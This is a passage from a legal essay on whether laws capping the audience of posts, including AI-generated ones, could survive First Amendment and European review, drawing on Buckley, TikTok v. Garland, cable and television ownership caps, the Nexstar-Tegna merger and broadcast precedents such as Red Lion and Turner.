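*Playboy* is about laws that depend on content, and reach rules are appealing because they need not depend on it. The more awkward precedent for a content-neutral limit is *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision on a federal statute that capped how much people could give to candidates and how much they could spend on their own political messages. No one could spend more than $1,000 a year advocating the election or defeat of a particular candidate, so buying a single quarter-page advertisement for that purpose in a big city newspaper would have been a crime.

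The spending caps applied regardless of the opinions people expressed, but the Court held that they restricted speech because a limit on spending reduces the number of issues discussed, the depth of discussion and "the size of the audience reached". In a footnote, it compared the freedom to speak under a spending cap with the freedom to drive as far as one likes on a single tank of gasoline.

Defenders of the spending caps compared them to noise limits, as supporters of circuit breakers also do. They argued that if a city may limit the decibels of a sound truck, Congress may limit the volume of dollars. The Supreme Court replied in another footnote that the decibel rule in *Kovacs* limited how people used a sound truck, not how much they used it. A quiet truck could drive around all day. The spending caps limited how much people could use almost every means of communication.

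A limit on views is more like the spending caps than the decibel rule, because it restricts how far a message goes and leaves the speaker no quieter way to continue. But the million-viewer law would pause a video for only 24 hours and would not stop the author from publishing elsewhere, whereas the spending caps lasted the whole year and covered every medium that cost money.

*Buckley* also weakens one of the main reasons for wanting such a limit. Some people defended the spending caps as a way to give citizens more equal influence over elections, and Miller's case for limiting mass speech has a similar basis. The Supreme Court called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". But it upheld the limits on gifts to candidates, because a large gift can buy favours and the size of a gift adds little to what the giver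 expresses. A government can therefore limit quantity to prevent corruption, but not to make debate more equal.

This is still the law. In June 2026 the Court voted six to three to strike down limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, overruling a 2001 decision, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates*. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion (2026) repeats the sentence about audience size on its first page.

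### When a law may single out the largest

Many reach rules apply only above a certain size, which raises the suspicion that legislators chose the threshold to target speakers they dislike. The Supreme Court's main example is *Grosjean* (1936), which struck down a Louisiana tax on high-circulation newspapers. *TikTok v. Garland* upheld a law that named a single platform, and its reasoning bears on whether size alone could justify singling one out.

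The Supreme Court first asked whether the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law. The law regulated who owned the platform and placed no duty on the people who posted there, and no one had identified an earlier case that treated a rule about corporate control as a direct restriction on speech. But an effective ban on the platform would plainly burden its users. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, while Justice Sotomayor would have decided that it did. The First Amendment would more clearly apply to a law that caps views, since it would regulate the distribution of posts and not ownership.

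The Court then had to choose a level of scrutiny, which depended on whether the law was content-based in its wording or its purpose. The wording was content-neutral because it mentioned no topic or opinion, and because nobody on TikTok could escape the law by changing what they said. The purpose was harder to classify. The government wanted to protect data, but it also wanted to keep China from secretly changing what the recommendation algorithm showed Americans, and the users who sued argued that this second reason was about content. The Court did not decide whether they were right. It found that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data, so it applied intermediate scrutiny.

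Justice Gorsuch voted to uphold the law but had "serious reservations" about calling it neutral. He was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the second reason, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

The Court then considered the special characteristics that let Congress treat TikTok differently from its rivals. Scale was one of them, but the Court's concern here was that China might obtain American users' data, not that those users might believe something false. Foreign control mattered at least as much, because without it China could have obtained the data no more easily from TikTok than from other large platforms.

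Finally, the Court asked whether the law went too far. It deferred to the government's judgment on national security and accepted a danger that had not yet materialised as a justification. TikTok had proposed alternatives, including disclosure and limits on data sharing, but the justices held that a content-neutral law does not fail just because a less restrictive one might have worked. A government that slowed viral posts to promote honest debate could not count on the same deference.

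A size threshold is legally safest when the harm grows with size for a reason unrelated to what anyone says, as with a data leak, and less safe when size matters because more people hear the message. Exemptions can also make a neutral threshold easier to challenge. Another part of the TikTok statute covers foreign-controlled apps with more than a million monthly users but exempts those that exist mainly for product, business or travel reviews. TikTok argued that this exemption made the statute content-based. The Court didn't decide whether it did, because Congress had named TikTok separately, so the exemption didn't affect TikTok's case.

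### The European approach

The European Court of Human Rights treats interference with distribution as interference with expression. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the Swiss authorities refused to let an electronics company receive Soviet television by satellite dish for a demonstration at a trade fair. The court held that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the means of transmission and reception as well as the content, and the company won. Under this reasoning, a law that capped views would restrict expression even if it mentioned no topic.

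The state can then try to justify it, and European judges accept aims that *Buckley* rules out. British election law once barred people other than candidates from spending more than £5 on publications to promote a candidate locally. Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, was prosecuted after having some 25,000 leaflets distributed in Halifax before an election. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the judges accepted equality between candidates as a legitimate aim, but they found a violation because the £5 limit was so low that it acted as a total barrier to her message. A higher limit might have survived, so in Europe the level of a limit can decide the case, as Miller's and Brown's arguments about high and low limits suggest it should.

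The EU's Digital Services Act applies some of this thinking to companies' own decisions. Although demotion is milder than removal, Article 17 requires a hosting service to explain either one to the affected user. The service must give the facts behind its decision, say whether automated tools played a part, identify the law or term of service the post broke, and explain how the user can contest the decision.

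The duty covers posts that a platform considers illegal or contrary to its terms. A pause that applies to every video once it reaches a million viewers doesn't clearly fit either description, because the author has done nothing wrong. If European legislators wanted platforms to tell authors about the pause, they would probably have to write that into the law.

### Three view caps

Suppose a legislature is choosing among three versions of the million-viewer law. The first pauses every post at a million viewers, the second pauses only political posts, and the third pauses only AI-generated posts.

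A one-day pause on all viral posts would be neutral in its wording, so an American court would look at its purpose. Most of the harms that could justify the pause come from what viewers believe after watching. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test it uses for rules on conduct, partly because the government's interest arose from a belief that the communication itself was harmful. If legislators say they want to slow viral posts because some are fakes, they risk the same result. They would do better with a reason such as competition between media companies, which the Court has accepted for cable television, but the pause would then have to promote competition, and it is not obvious how a day's delay would do that.

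Even under intermediate scrutiny, a court would ask whether the law burdens substantially more speech than it needs to. Nearly every post that reaches a million viewers is lawful, and more than half of the popular fakes in the British sample had little or no potential for harm. A short pause might survive if the government had good evidence that the delay prevents violence. A permanent cap at a million viewers would look much more like the spending limits struck down in *Buckley v. Valeo*. Platforms would bring their own claim against either rule under *Moody v. NetChoice*.

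European judges would weigh the same facts without first deciding whether the purpose concerns content. Preventing disorder is a legitimate aim under Article 10, but the government would have to explain why it needed to pause all viral posts all year instead of only during a few days of unrest in one region.

In the United States, a reach limit that covers only political posts would be harder to defend than a broader one, even though it restricts far fewer posts and concentrates on the area where deception worries people most. A law that applies because of the topic discussed is content-based even if it treats every opinion alike, and the First Amendment protects political debate most strongly. The limit would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny.

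The category would also be hard to define. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court found the words "relative to a clearly identified candidate" so vague that it read them as covering only messages that expressly urge a vote for or against someone. That made the spending cap easy to avoid, because anyone could praise a candidate without telling people how to vote. A cap on political posts would face the same choice. A broad definition would slow news, satire and arguments about hospital waiting times, while a narrow one would miss the kowtow video, which never mentions an election. In Europe the narrower scope would count in the law's favour, but the Strasbourg court also strongly protects political expression, and *Bowman* suggests that it would look closely at how low the cap was set.

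**AI-generated posts only.** A government could argue that "made with AI" is a neutral category because it describes how someone produced a post, not what the post says. It covers a shoe advert and an attack on a president alike. A person who drew the kowtow scene by hand, or hired actors to perform it, could send the same message to any number of people. This helps the government, because the message itself doesn't trigger the pause, but it also lets challengers ask why the same scene becomes a problem only when software makes it. The Court has warned that rules that discriminate among media "often present serious First Amendment concerns".

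The government's reason for the law would probably determine which test courts apply. If the government says that realistic fakes deceive people, strict scrutiny becomes likely because that reason concerns what viewers come to believe. It could say instead that software makes posts so easily that they crowd out everything else. That reason concerns volume, but limiting each post's audience does little to reduce the number of posts. The law would also leave out real pictures with false captions, which make up most visual misinformation on X. Content-neutral laws need not solve a whole problem at once, as the Supreme Court repeated when it upheld the TikTok law, but a large gap can make judges doubt the stated reason. This analysis assumes that the First Amendment covers AI output, as *The Disintegration of Free Speech* concludes.

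Legislators would soon want exceptions. A pause on all AI-generated posts would delay animated films, translated speeches and videos by people who use a synthetic voice because they cannot speak. Limiting the law to realistic depictions of real people, or exempting parody, would spare many of these. But someone would then have to judge what each video shows or whether it is a joke, so the law would regulate content as well as reach.

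## Caps on audience size for newspapers, cable and television

The three view caps are hypothetical, but American governments have based rules on audience size since the 1930s. Louisiana taxed newspapers above a certain circulation. Congress ordered a limit on how many subscribers one cable company could serve. Since 2004, federal rules have barred any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39 percent of American households. Judges struck down some of these rules and let others stand, and they cared less about how large the number was than about how the government had chosen it.

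### Taxes on large newspapers

In 1934 Louisiana imposed a 2 percent tax on the advertising income of every publication that circulated more than 20,000 copies a week, or only about 3,000 a day for a daily newspaper. Thirteen newspapers were above the threshold. Four rival dailies just below it and the state's 120 weeklies paid nothing. Once a paper crossed the threshold, the tax applied to all its advertising income, so a paper with a hypothetical $500,000 in advertising income could owe $10,000 after selling a few hundred extra copies.

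Nine publishers sued, and in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax. Justice Sutherland wrote that it restrained newspapers by cutting their income and discouraging them from growing. He compared it to the "taxes on knowledge" that the British Parliament imposed from 1712, which kept cheap newspapers from ordinary readers. He added that newspapers had to pay the same taxes as other businesses, but that this tax depended on circulation and looked like a device to limit it.

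The opinion never mentioned Senator Huey Long, a former governor who still controlled the state legislature, according to MTSU's *Grosjean v. American Press Co. (1936)*. All but one of the thirteen taxed papers had opposed him. He and the governor had sent every legislator a circular that accused "lying newspapers" of a "vicious campaign" and called the measure "a tax on lying". Later judges disagreed about whether the Court struck down the tax because of this motive or because of the tax's design.

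*Minneapolis Star* (1983) involved a similar tax, but the record contained no sign that legislators had wanted to punish the newspaper's publisher. Minnesota exempted publications from its sales tax but, from 1971, taxed the paper and ink they used. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used in a year. After that, only 11 publishers, with 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers, owed anything. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total, $608,634 out of $893,355.

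The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax too. Justice O'Connor reasoned that a government that taxes every business is restrained by the voters it would anger by raising the tax. If only newspapers pay, that restraint is weaker, and the threat of an increase alone can discourage criticism. Minnesota argued that its tax cost newspapers less than the ordinary sales tax would have. O'Connor replied that a state with the power to treat newspapers differently could treat them worse later, and that judges are badly placed to compare tax burdens.

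O'Connor also objected to the $100,000 exemption, and eight of the nine justices supported that part of the opinion. Minnesota called the exemption fair because large publishers could better afford the tax. O'Connor thought the power to design a tax that only a few papers paid had too much "potential for abuse", whatever the legislators had intended.

This reasoning is a problem for reach rules, because a high threshold always picks out a few well-known companies. A special tax on AI companies with more than 100 million users would closely resemble Minnesota's if courts treat those companies as speakers. But O'Connor left room for other rules. Newspapers must obey antitrust and wage laws like any other business, and she allowed an exception for "special characteristics," which the Supreme Court later relied on to uphold the TikTok law. Minnesota's tax did not qualify because its only purpose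 was to raise revenue, which the state could have done by taxing all businesses.

### How many subscribers one cable company may reach

In the cable industry, the government had a better argument that size itself was a special characteristic. A cable company chooses which channels to carry, and in the early 1990s a new channel that the biggest companies refused might never have found enough viewers to survive. In the Cable Act of 1992, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable, to limit how many subscribers one company could reach. The FCC set the limit at 30 percent in 1993 but suspended it because a trial judge had found the statute unconstitutional.

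Time Warner argued that the statute restricted its speech by shrinking its potential audience, and that Congress had acted out of concern about content. A congressional report had described a risk that a few media owners would slant the news to fit their biases or shut out unpopular views. The company likened this reasoning to the aim of equalizing influence, which the Supreme Court had rejected in *Buckley v. Valeo*.

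Judge Ginsburg (2000), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) in *Time Warner Entertainment v. USA*, rejected the comparison. *Buckley* concerned a law aimed at the effect of speech on its audience. The Supreme Court had since held in *Turner* (1994) that a cable rule can make room for other speakers without depending on content. The D.C. Circuit therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the statute. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Justice Department's *Consumer Fedn. Am. v. FCC* notes.

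*Buckley* still seems the closer comparison for a limit on views. A cable company that served most homes in a city could stop a rival channel from reaching them. Someone whose video has 5 million viewers competes with others for attention but cannot stop them from posting. The cable ruling would give more support to a limit on the number of people one dominant platform may serve, because the platform controls what its users see. Even then, the government would have to show that speakers who lost access to the platform had no other outlet.

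### The same 30 percent, calculated twice

The statute was valid, but it left the size of the cap to the FCC. To justify a 30 percent cap, the agency estimated how much of the market had to stay open to a new channel after the biggest cable companies had turned it down. In 1999 it estimated that an average channel needed 15 million subscribers to be viable, or 18.56 percent of the roughly 80 million households that paid for television. The FCC rounded this up to 20 percent.

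The FCC then assumed that a channel would reach only half the subscribers of the companies that agreed to carry it, because of limited channel capacity and differences in programming tastes. To reach 20 percent of all subscribers, a channel therefore needed companies serving 40 percent of them to be willing to consider it, a share the FCC called the "open field". If the two largest companies each had 30 percent of subscribers and both refused the channel, exactly 40 percent remained.

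If a channel needs a share *s* of all subscribers, reaches a fraction *r* of the subscribers whose cable company carries it, and must survive refusals from the *k* largest companies, then the cap on each company's share of subscribers is (1 − *s*/*r*)/*k*.

| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| All subscribers | About 80 million | About 96 million |
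| Share needed (*s*) | 18.56%, rounded to 20% | 19.8% |
| Fraction reached once carried (*r*) | 50% | 27.42% |
| Open field (*s*/*r*) | 40% | About 72%, which the FCC put at 70% |
| Refusals a channel must survive (*k*) | 2 | 1 |
| Cap | 30% | 30% |

In *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit accepted that the government could stop any single company from being able to kill a new channel by refusing to carry it. With the 1999 figures, a cap of 60 percent would be enough to do that. The FCC could reach its 30 percent cap only by assuming that two companies would refuse the same channel.

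One possibility was that cable companies would collude, but the FCC had no evidence that they had done so or were likely to. It mainly argued that collusion is less likely when there are more companies. Williams pointed out that this is always true, so it cannot show which limit is right.

The other possibility was that two companies would each refuse a channel independently. The statute covered the size of one company and the "joint actions" of several, and Williams held that two companies making separate editorial choices were not acting jointly. The FCC also argued that more companies would make more varied choices. Williams asked whether the government could have an important interest in going from 100 possible combinations of companies to 101. He thought it would be odd if the government could force a city's only daily newspaper to split in two when it cannot force the paper to print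 a reply from someone it has criticised.

The 30 percent limit therefore failed intermediate scrutiny less than a year after the same court upheld the statute behind it. Williams wrote that the power to impose some limit "is not authority to impose any limit imaginable".

Williams was harsher about a companion rule that limited channels in which a cable company had a stake to 40 percent of its capacity. The FCC had said only that 40 percent balanced its goals. Williams did not expect an agency to prove that 40 was better than 39 or 41, but he wanted to know why 50 was too high and 30 too low. The FCC pointed out that no company had complained about having to change its programming. He answered that this did not show whether companies had dropped plans because of the rule.

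When the FCC returned to the subscriber limit in 2008, it asked whether a channel could survive if one company refused to carry it, as Williams had said it could. This time it used a study of how long channels had lasted between 1984 and 2001, which suggested that a channel needed 19.03 million subscribers for a 70 percent chance of surviving five years. It also estimated that an average channel reached only 27.42 percent of the subscribers of a company that carried it, because cable companies put many new channels in digital packages that fewer people bought. The FCC again set the limit at 30 percent.

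The result depended almost entirely on that second estimate. If the FCC had kept its earlier figure of 50 percent, the cap would have been 60 percent. If it had combined the new figures with the old test of two refusals, the cap would have been 15 percent. The formula is neutral about content, but a regulator could still reach almost any number by changing the assumptions.

Comcast sued because the limit kept it from growing. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Ginsburg (2009) was somewhat sarcastic about the return of the 30 percent figure. He wrote for a panel that included Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice. The judges found the limit arbitrary, mainly because the FCC had largely left satellite television out of its model. Satellite companies served about a third of subscribers, and almost half of their customers had come from cable. If a cable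 company refused a popular new channel, its customers could switch to satellite. The FCC had said this effect would be "quite difficult" to measure, but the court did not accept that as a reason to ignore it.

The court struck down the rule without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. The FCC had failed to meet a basic requirement of administrative law, that an agency must look at the relevant facts and explain its choice. If an agency set a limit on how many people may see a post, it would have to meet the same requirement.

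The 1999 cable limit was also milder than a view cap because it didn't count customers a company won by building new cables in competition with an existing operator. It therefore mostly affected mergers and acquisitions. The million-viewer law would have no such exception, and a video would reach its limit because people wanted to watch it.

### The 39 percent television cap

Since 1941, the FCC has limited how many stations one owner may hold. The television limit that year was three stations in scattered places. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (Gomez, 2026) recounts that the FCC raised it to five in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in 1984. Congress blocked an FCC proposal to phase the limit out. The FCC then kept the twelve-station limit and also barred any owner from reaching more than 25 percent of households. Congress raised this audience cap to 35 percent in 1996.

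In 2003 the FCC raised the cap to 45 percent, and Congress responded within months by setting it at 39. That number was a political compromise, just high enough for Viacom and News Corporation, which then owned CBS and Fox, to keep all their stations.

The television ownership cap is based on potential reach. The FCC adds up the households in every market where a company owns a station, whether or not they watch it, so a station with few viewers counts as much toward the cap as the most popular one in the same market. The cap restricts who owns stations but doesn't limit the audience for any programme or message. A network can show a football match to the whole country through local stations that other companies own. The cap therefore burdens viewers directly much less than a cap on views would.

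Under a rule called the UHF discount, introduced in 1985, the FCC counts only half of a market's households toward a company's reach when its station there broadcasts on UHF, the higher-frequency channels. UHF signals once reached fewer homes than VHF signals, but this reason for the discount mostly disappeared when stations switched to digital broadcasting in 2009. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it the next year. A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 percent of households and still comply with a 39 percent cap.

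The discount explains why two figures circulate for the merger of the station owners Nexstar and Tegna. Reuters' *Nexstar says it is losing millions as it seeks quick review* (2026) put the combined company's reach at 80 percent of households, while Eichelberger and Brown (2026), in *Nexstar says preliminary US injunction goes too far, should be reversed*, gave 54.5 percent. If the discount accounts for the whole gap, markets with about 51 percent of households count at half their size, or 25.5 percent, and markets with about 29 percent count in full. Both figures are far above the 39 percent cap.

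Courts have judged broadcast ownership limits more leniently than the cable cap. Because the government has to license a limited number of frequencies, judges have asked only whether such limits are a reasonable way to serve the public. In *Fox Television Stations v. FCC* (2002), the D.C. Circuit used this test and rejected the networks' claim that the 35 percent cap violated their free speech rights. It still sent the cap back to the FCC because, as with the cable cap, the agency had not justified it.

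### The repeal and the Nexstar merger

On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted to repeal the cap over the dissent of Anna Gomez, its only Democratic commissioner. The repeal appeared in the Federal Register on 12 November and takes effect on 11 January 2027. The FCC will then review whether each large merger serves localism, competition and viewpoint diversity. The FCC (2026) argues that the media market has changed too much for a blanket ban and that some mergers above 39 percent would benefit the public. It points to radio, where Congress ended a similar national limit in 1996, and calls its experience with individual reviews there positive.

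Whether the FCC could do this depends on what Congress did in 2004. The agency argues that Congress only told it to "modify its rules", and that a power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again. It also cites the *Fox* litigation, in which the D.C. Circuit treated the earlier 35 percent figure as a starting point that the FCC could revisit.

Gomez answers that the *Fox* decisions came before the 2004 law and depended on a part of the statute that Congress then changed. At the time, the FCC had to review the cap regularly. In 2004 Congress exempted the 39 percent limit from that review and ordered any company that exceeded it by acquiring stations to comply within two years. Congress also barred the FCC from applying forbearance, its power to stop enforcing statutory provisions, to the limit. Gomez points out that forbearance applies only to statutes, so the ban makes sense only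 if the 39 percent figure is part of the law.

Gomez's reading seems stronger, though it isn't conclusive. Ending a mandatory review could mean that the FCC no longer has to reconsider the number but still can. The other two changes are harder to explain if the FCC was already free to abolish the limit at any time. Gomez also cites two Republicans who worked on the 2004 compromise, Mike O'Rielly and Tom DeLay, who both say that only Congress can change the cap.

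The answer also determines how much justification the number needs. An agency must give reasons for a rule, and the cable caps failed because the agency's reasons were inadequate. Congress doesn't have to justify a number in a statute to the same standard. If Congress fixed the cap at 39 percent, it would probably survive the lenient test for broadcasting even though the number came from a political bargain.

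No court has yet ruled on this question, although the Nexstar merger came close to raising it. On 19 March 2026, staff in the FCC's Media Bureau waived the cap and approved Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, which closed the same day. *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026), an FCC press release from Commissioner Gomez's office, objected that this avoided a vote by the full commission.

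Opponents of the Nexstar-Tegna merger appealed the FCC's approval to the D.C. Circuit, which dismissed their appeals in July, according to Jacobson's *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal* (2026). The judges also refused to suspend the approval. According to Broadband Breakfast's *D.C. Circuit Tosses Challenges to FCC Approval of the Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026), the opponents had gone to court too early. The judges noted that another court had already ordered Nexstar to keep Tegna's business separate, so the harm the opponents feared was not certain.

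That order came from an antitrust case in California. The satellite company DirecTV and several states had sued under the Clayton Act, which bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition. On 17 April Judge Troy Nunley found that they were likely to win and ordered Nexstar to stop combining the two companies, according to Paul Weiss' *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Preventing Nexstar-TEGNA Merger Integration* (2026). He rejected the argument that the FCC's approval was enough antitrust review (Michigan Public, 2026). On the day of the FCC's repeal vote, he ruled that Nexstar had broken his order through board appointments, according to Bastidas' *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments* (2026).

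Nexstar appealed, asking the court to loosen the order rather than lift it entirely (The Desk, *Nexstar asks appeals court to ease burden of legal injunction over TEGNA*, 2026). Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 17 November (Jacobson, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*, 2026). They had not announced a decision by early December. The trial is set for early July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

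### A fixed number or a case-by-case decision

Repealing the cap leaves officials to decide which companies may reach most of the country. Suppose two station owners each want to grow from 35 to 50 percent of households, and one of them broadcasts news that flatters the president. A 39 percent cap would stop both. Under individual review, the FCC can approve the flattering company and reject the other, citing localism or viewpoint diversity. Even if the FCC is unbiased, an owner who expects to need its approval next year has a reason to soften its coverage of the government this year. O'Connor worried about this kind of pressure in *Minneapolis Star*.

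Gomez accuses the FCC of already favouring the administration's friends and calls the quick approval of the Nexstar merger part of a "Billionaire Buddy Bypass". She also describes an issue that neither of two FCC procedures addressed. Opponents argued that the merger would raise the fees that cable and satellite companies pay to carry local stations, and that customers would end up paying them. The Media Bureau declined to consider this, saying it belonged in a general rulemaking. In its repeal order, the FCC said the issue belonged in reviews of individual mergers or in a separate rulemaking.

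The FCC's argument for flexibility has some merit, because a fixed cap treats harmless and harmful mergers alike. The 39 percent cap was also not strictly fixed, since the Media Bureau waived it for the largest deal in the industry's history. When waivers are easy to get, officials have nearly as much discretion as they would without a cap.

Antitrust law offers another kind of individual review. Nunley had to judge the merger's effect on competition, which didn't require deciding whose views deserved more airtime. Because antitrust law applies to businesses generally, it avoids much of the danger of a rule written for the press. But it doesn't treat a large audience as a harm in itself, so a company that reaches 80 percent of households could win an antitrust case by showing that it faces enough competition, even if its owner has great influence over what voters hear.

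A fixed number is fairer than discretion only if the government chooses it fairly. Louisiana's 20,000-copy threshold looked neutral but fell on Long's critics, and the UHF discount shows that a regulator can change who complies without changing the number. The cable cases suggest that a legislature could defend a view cap against such suspicions by naming a harm that grows with size, gathering evidence for it, showing why a higher limit would not work, and changing the number when the facts changed. The FCC's cable cap, by contrast, stayed at 30 percent from 1993 to 2009 while satellite companies gained a third of the market.

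The rumour example shows how hard it would be to justify a particular limit for AI-generated content. The limit of 100,000 viewers rested on an invented one-in-a-million chance of violence. If the true chance is one in 10 million, a limit of a million viewers is just as safe. The legislature would have to rely on a probability that nobody can measure well to justify a tenfold difference in how many lawful posts it slowed. The FCC at least had data on which channels had survived.

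The FCC has also scheduled a vote for December 2026 on turning its local radio and television ownership limits into baselines, according to Coats (2026), in *FCC to Vote on Lifting Radio’s Hard Local Ownership Caps*. A baseline still marks where closer review begins, but officials decide who may exceed it. If a legislature used the same design for viral posts, a platform would need an official's permission to keep spreading a video past a million viewers, and that official would have to watch the video to decide.

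## Special rules for broadcasting, and whether their reasons fit AI

An official who decided which videos may keep spreading would have more control over online speech than American law now gives anyone. The government has long had that kind of control over radio and television. The FCC licenses every station, and for decades it also required stations to air opposing views and to keep indecent language off the air when children were likely to be listening. When Florida imposed a similar duty on newspapers to print replies, the Supreme Court struck down the law.

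Judges justified the special rules for broadcasting on the grounds that radio frequencies are scarce and broadcasts enter the home uninvited. Cable also got some special rules, because one company supplied most of a household's television through a single wire. A government that wants such rules for AI services would have to show that the services share one of these features, or find another reason.

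### Scarce frequencies

Before 1927 the US government had no effective way to decide who broadcast on which frequency, and stations drowned each other out. Congress then created a commission to license them in the public interest. Its successor, the FCC, went beyond preventing interference, and one of its rules limited the time stations could give to network programmes, to leave room for local ones. In the Supreme Court case *National Broadcasting Co. v. U.S.* (1943), Justice Frankfurter rejected the networks' free speech claim because radio, unlike other ways of speaking, "inherently is not available to all". He reasoned that if the FCC's rules violated the First Amendment, so would every refusal of a licence.

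A dispute at WGCB, a local station in Pennsylvania, took this reasoning further. In November 1964 the station aired a 15-minute programme in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book criticising the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges and had then worked for a publication with Communist ties. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, and WGCB refused. The FCC ordered the station to provide it under the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public issues and present opposing sides fairly, at the broadcaster's expense if no sponsor would pay.

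The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice White imagined 100 people seeking licences for 10 frequencies. The government has to reject 90 of them, and the ten it licenses have no better constitutional claim to the airwaves than the rest. The government may therefore make the ten share their frequencies and act as proxies for the whole community. White concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of broadcasters.

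The broadcasters objected that stations would avoid controversial subjects so they wouldn't owe anyone free time. White called this danger speculative. They also argued that scarcity was ending, and FCC figures for August 1968 gave them some support: 84 commercial UHF channels were still available in the hundred largest markets. White answered that demand for frequencies was growing too. He added that existing stations had loyal audiences and network contracts that newcomers lacked, and that they owed this head start to the government, which had licensed them first.

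White noted that a radio signal travels incomparably further than a voice. This mattered to him because far-reaching signals interfere with each other. He did not argue that a large audience is easier to mislead, and WGCB had to give Cook a chance to reply however many people had been listening.

Five years later the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of duty for newspapers. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* had published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his reply. A state law entitled him to a free reply as long and as prominent as the original. His supporters argued that newspapers had become local monopolies, which let a few owners shape public opinion and left critics nowhere to respond.

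In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Supreme Court that a responsible press is desirable but "cannot be legislated". Florida's right-of-reply law penalised a newspaper for what it had published, because a reply costs money to print and takes up space, and it interfered with the editors' choice of what to include. Burger thought that editors might decide "the safe course is to avoid controversy". White had called this fear speculative for radio in *Red Lion*, which Burger's opinion did not mention.

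The two decisions are hard to reconcile on economic grounds, since a daily newspaper could easily cost more to start than a radio station. They are consistent only if the rule depends on physical interference between broadcast signals. White had left open whether economic scarcity could justify a fairness duty. In 1994, the justices rejected a similar argument when the government tried to extend the broadcast test to cable.

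### Homes and children

At about two in the afternoon on 30 October 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played a recording of the comedian George Carlin listing and repeatedly saying the words that nobody could say on the public airwaves. A man who heard it while driving with his young son complained to the FCC. The station had warned listeners just beforehand that some might find the language offensive, and it knew of no other complaint. The FCC imposed no penalty, but it found the broadcast indecent and said it would keep the decision on file in case others complained.

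In *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), five Supreme Court justices upheld the FCC's decision. Justice Stevens wrote that broadcasting follows people into their homes, where their right to be left alone outweighs the rights of an intruder, though the man who complained was in his car. Because the audience keeps tuning in and out, a warning at the start of a programme doesn't reach everyone. Children can also understand a broadcast before they can read, and a radio station can't turn them away as a bookshop can, because it can't see who is listening.

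Stevens kept the ruling narrow. The FCC wanted to move indecent language to hours when fewer children were listening, and the justices did not decide whether an occasional swear word would justify a penalty or whether the broadcast would justify a criminal prosecution.

Reach determined when the fairness and indecency rules applied, since they covered one medium and not others, but what they required depended on content. To enforce the reply rule, the FCC had to decide whether an issue was controversial and whether a remark attacked someone's "honesty, character, integrity or like personal qualities". It also had to apply exceptions, such as one for attacks on foreign public figures. To enforce the indecency rule, it measured broadcasts against community standards. A fairness doctrine for chatbots would likewise require officials to decide whether answers about immigration were balanced,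 which is the kind of judgment that supporters of reach rules hope to avoid. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, saying that it chilled broadcasters' speech.

### One wire into the home

Cable television had room for dozens of channels, and its signals did not interfere with each other. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court therefore refused to apply the lenient broadcast test to cable. The government argued that the test was based on market failure, which also affected cable. Justice Kennedy replied that the test was based on the physical limits of the airwaves, and that market failure alone does not lower the protection of speech.

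Cable did matter in another way, because a cable company could cut a local broadcast station off from much of its audience. More than 60 percent of households with a television had cable, nearly always from a local monopoly. Congress found that most of these households could not easily go back to broadcast signals, because they had no aerial or no switch to change over. Cable companies also had a motive to drop stations, since the two competed for advertisers. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, a duty known as must-carry. Systems with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of their channels for this.

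Kennedy used this to distinguish *Tornillo*. Even the only daily newspaper in a town cannot stop readers from buying a paper from elsewhere, but a cable company can silence a competing channel "with a mere flick of the switch". He wrote that the First Amendment does not prevent the government from acting against such private control over a critical pathway of communication.

The must-carry rules for cable television are a closer precedent for regulating by reach than anything in broadcasting. They exempted the smallest cable systems and required the others to carry local stations, regardless of what those stations broadcast. A cable company could not reduce its obligation by changing its own programmes, so the Supreme Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

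Under that test the government still had to show that the danger to local stations was real and that must-carry would reduce it. In 1994 the justices found the evidence too thin and sent the case back. After more fact-finding, the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), partly because 94.5 percent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming to comply. In her dissent, O'Connor pointed out that the law's defenders now praised the "quality" and diversity of local programmes, which she took as a sign that the law had been about content all along.

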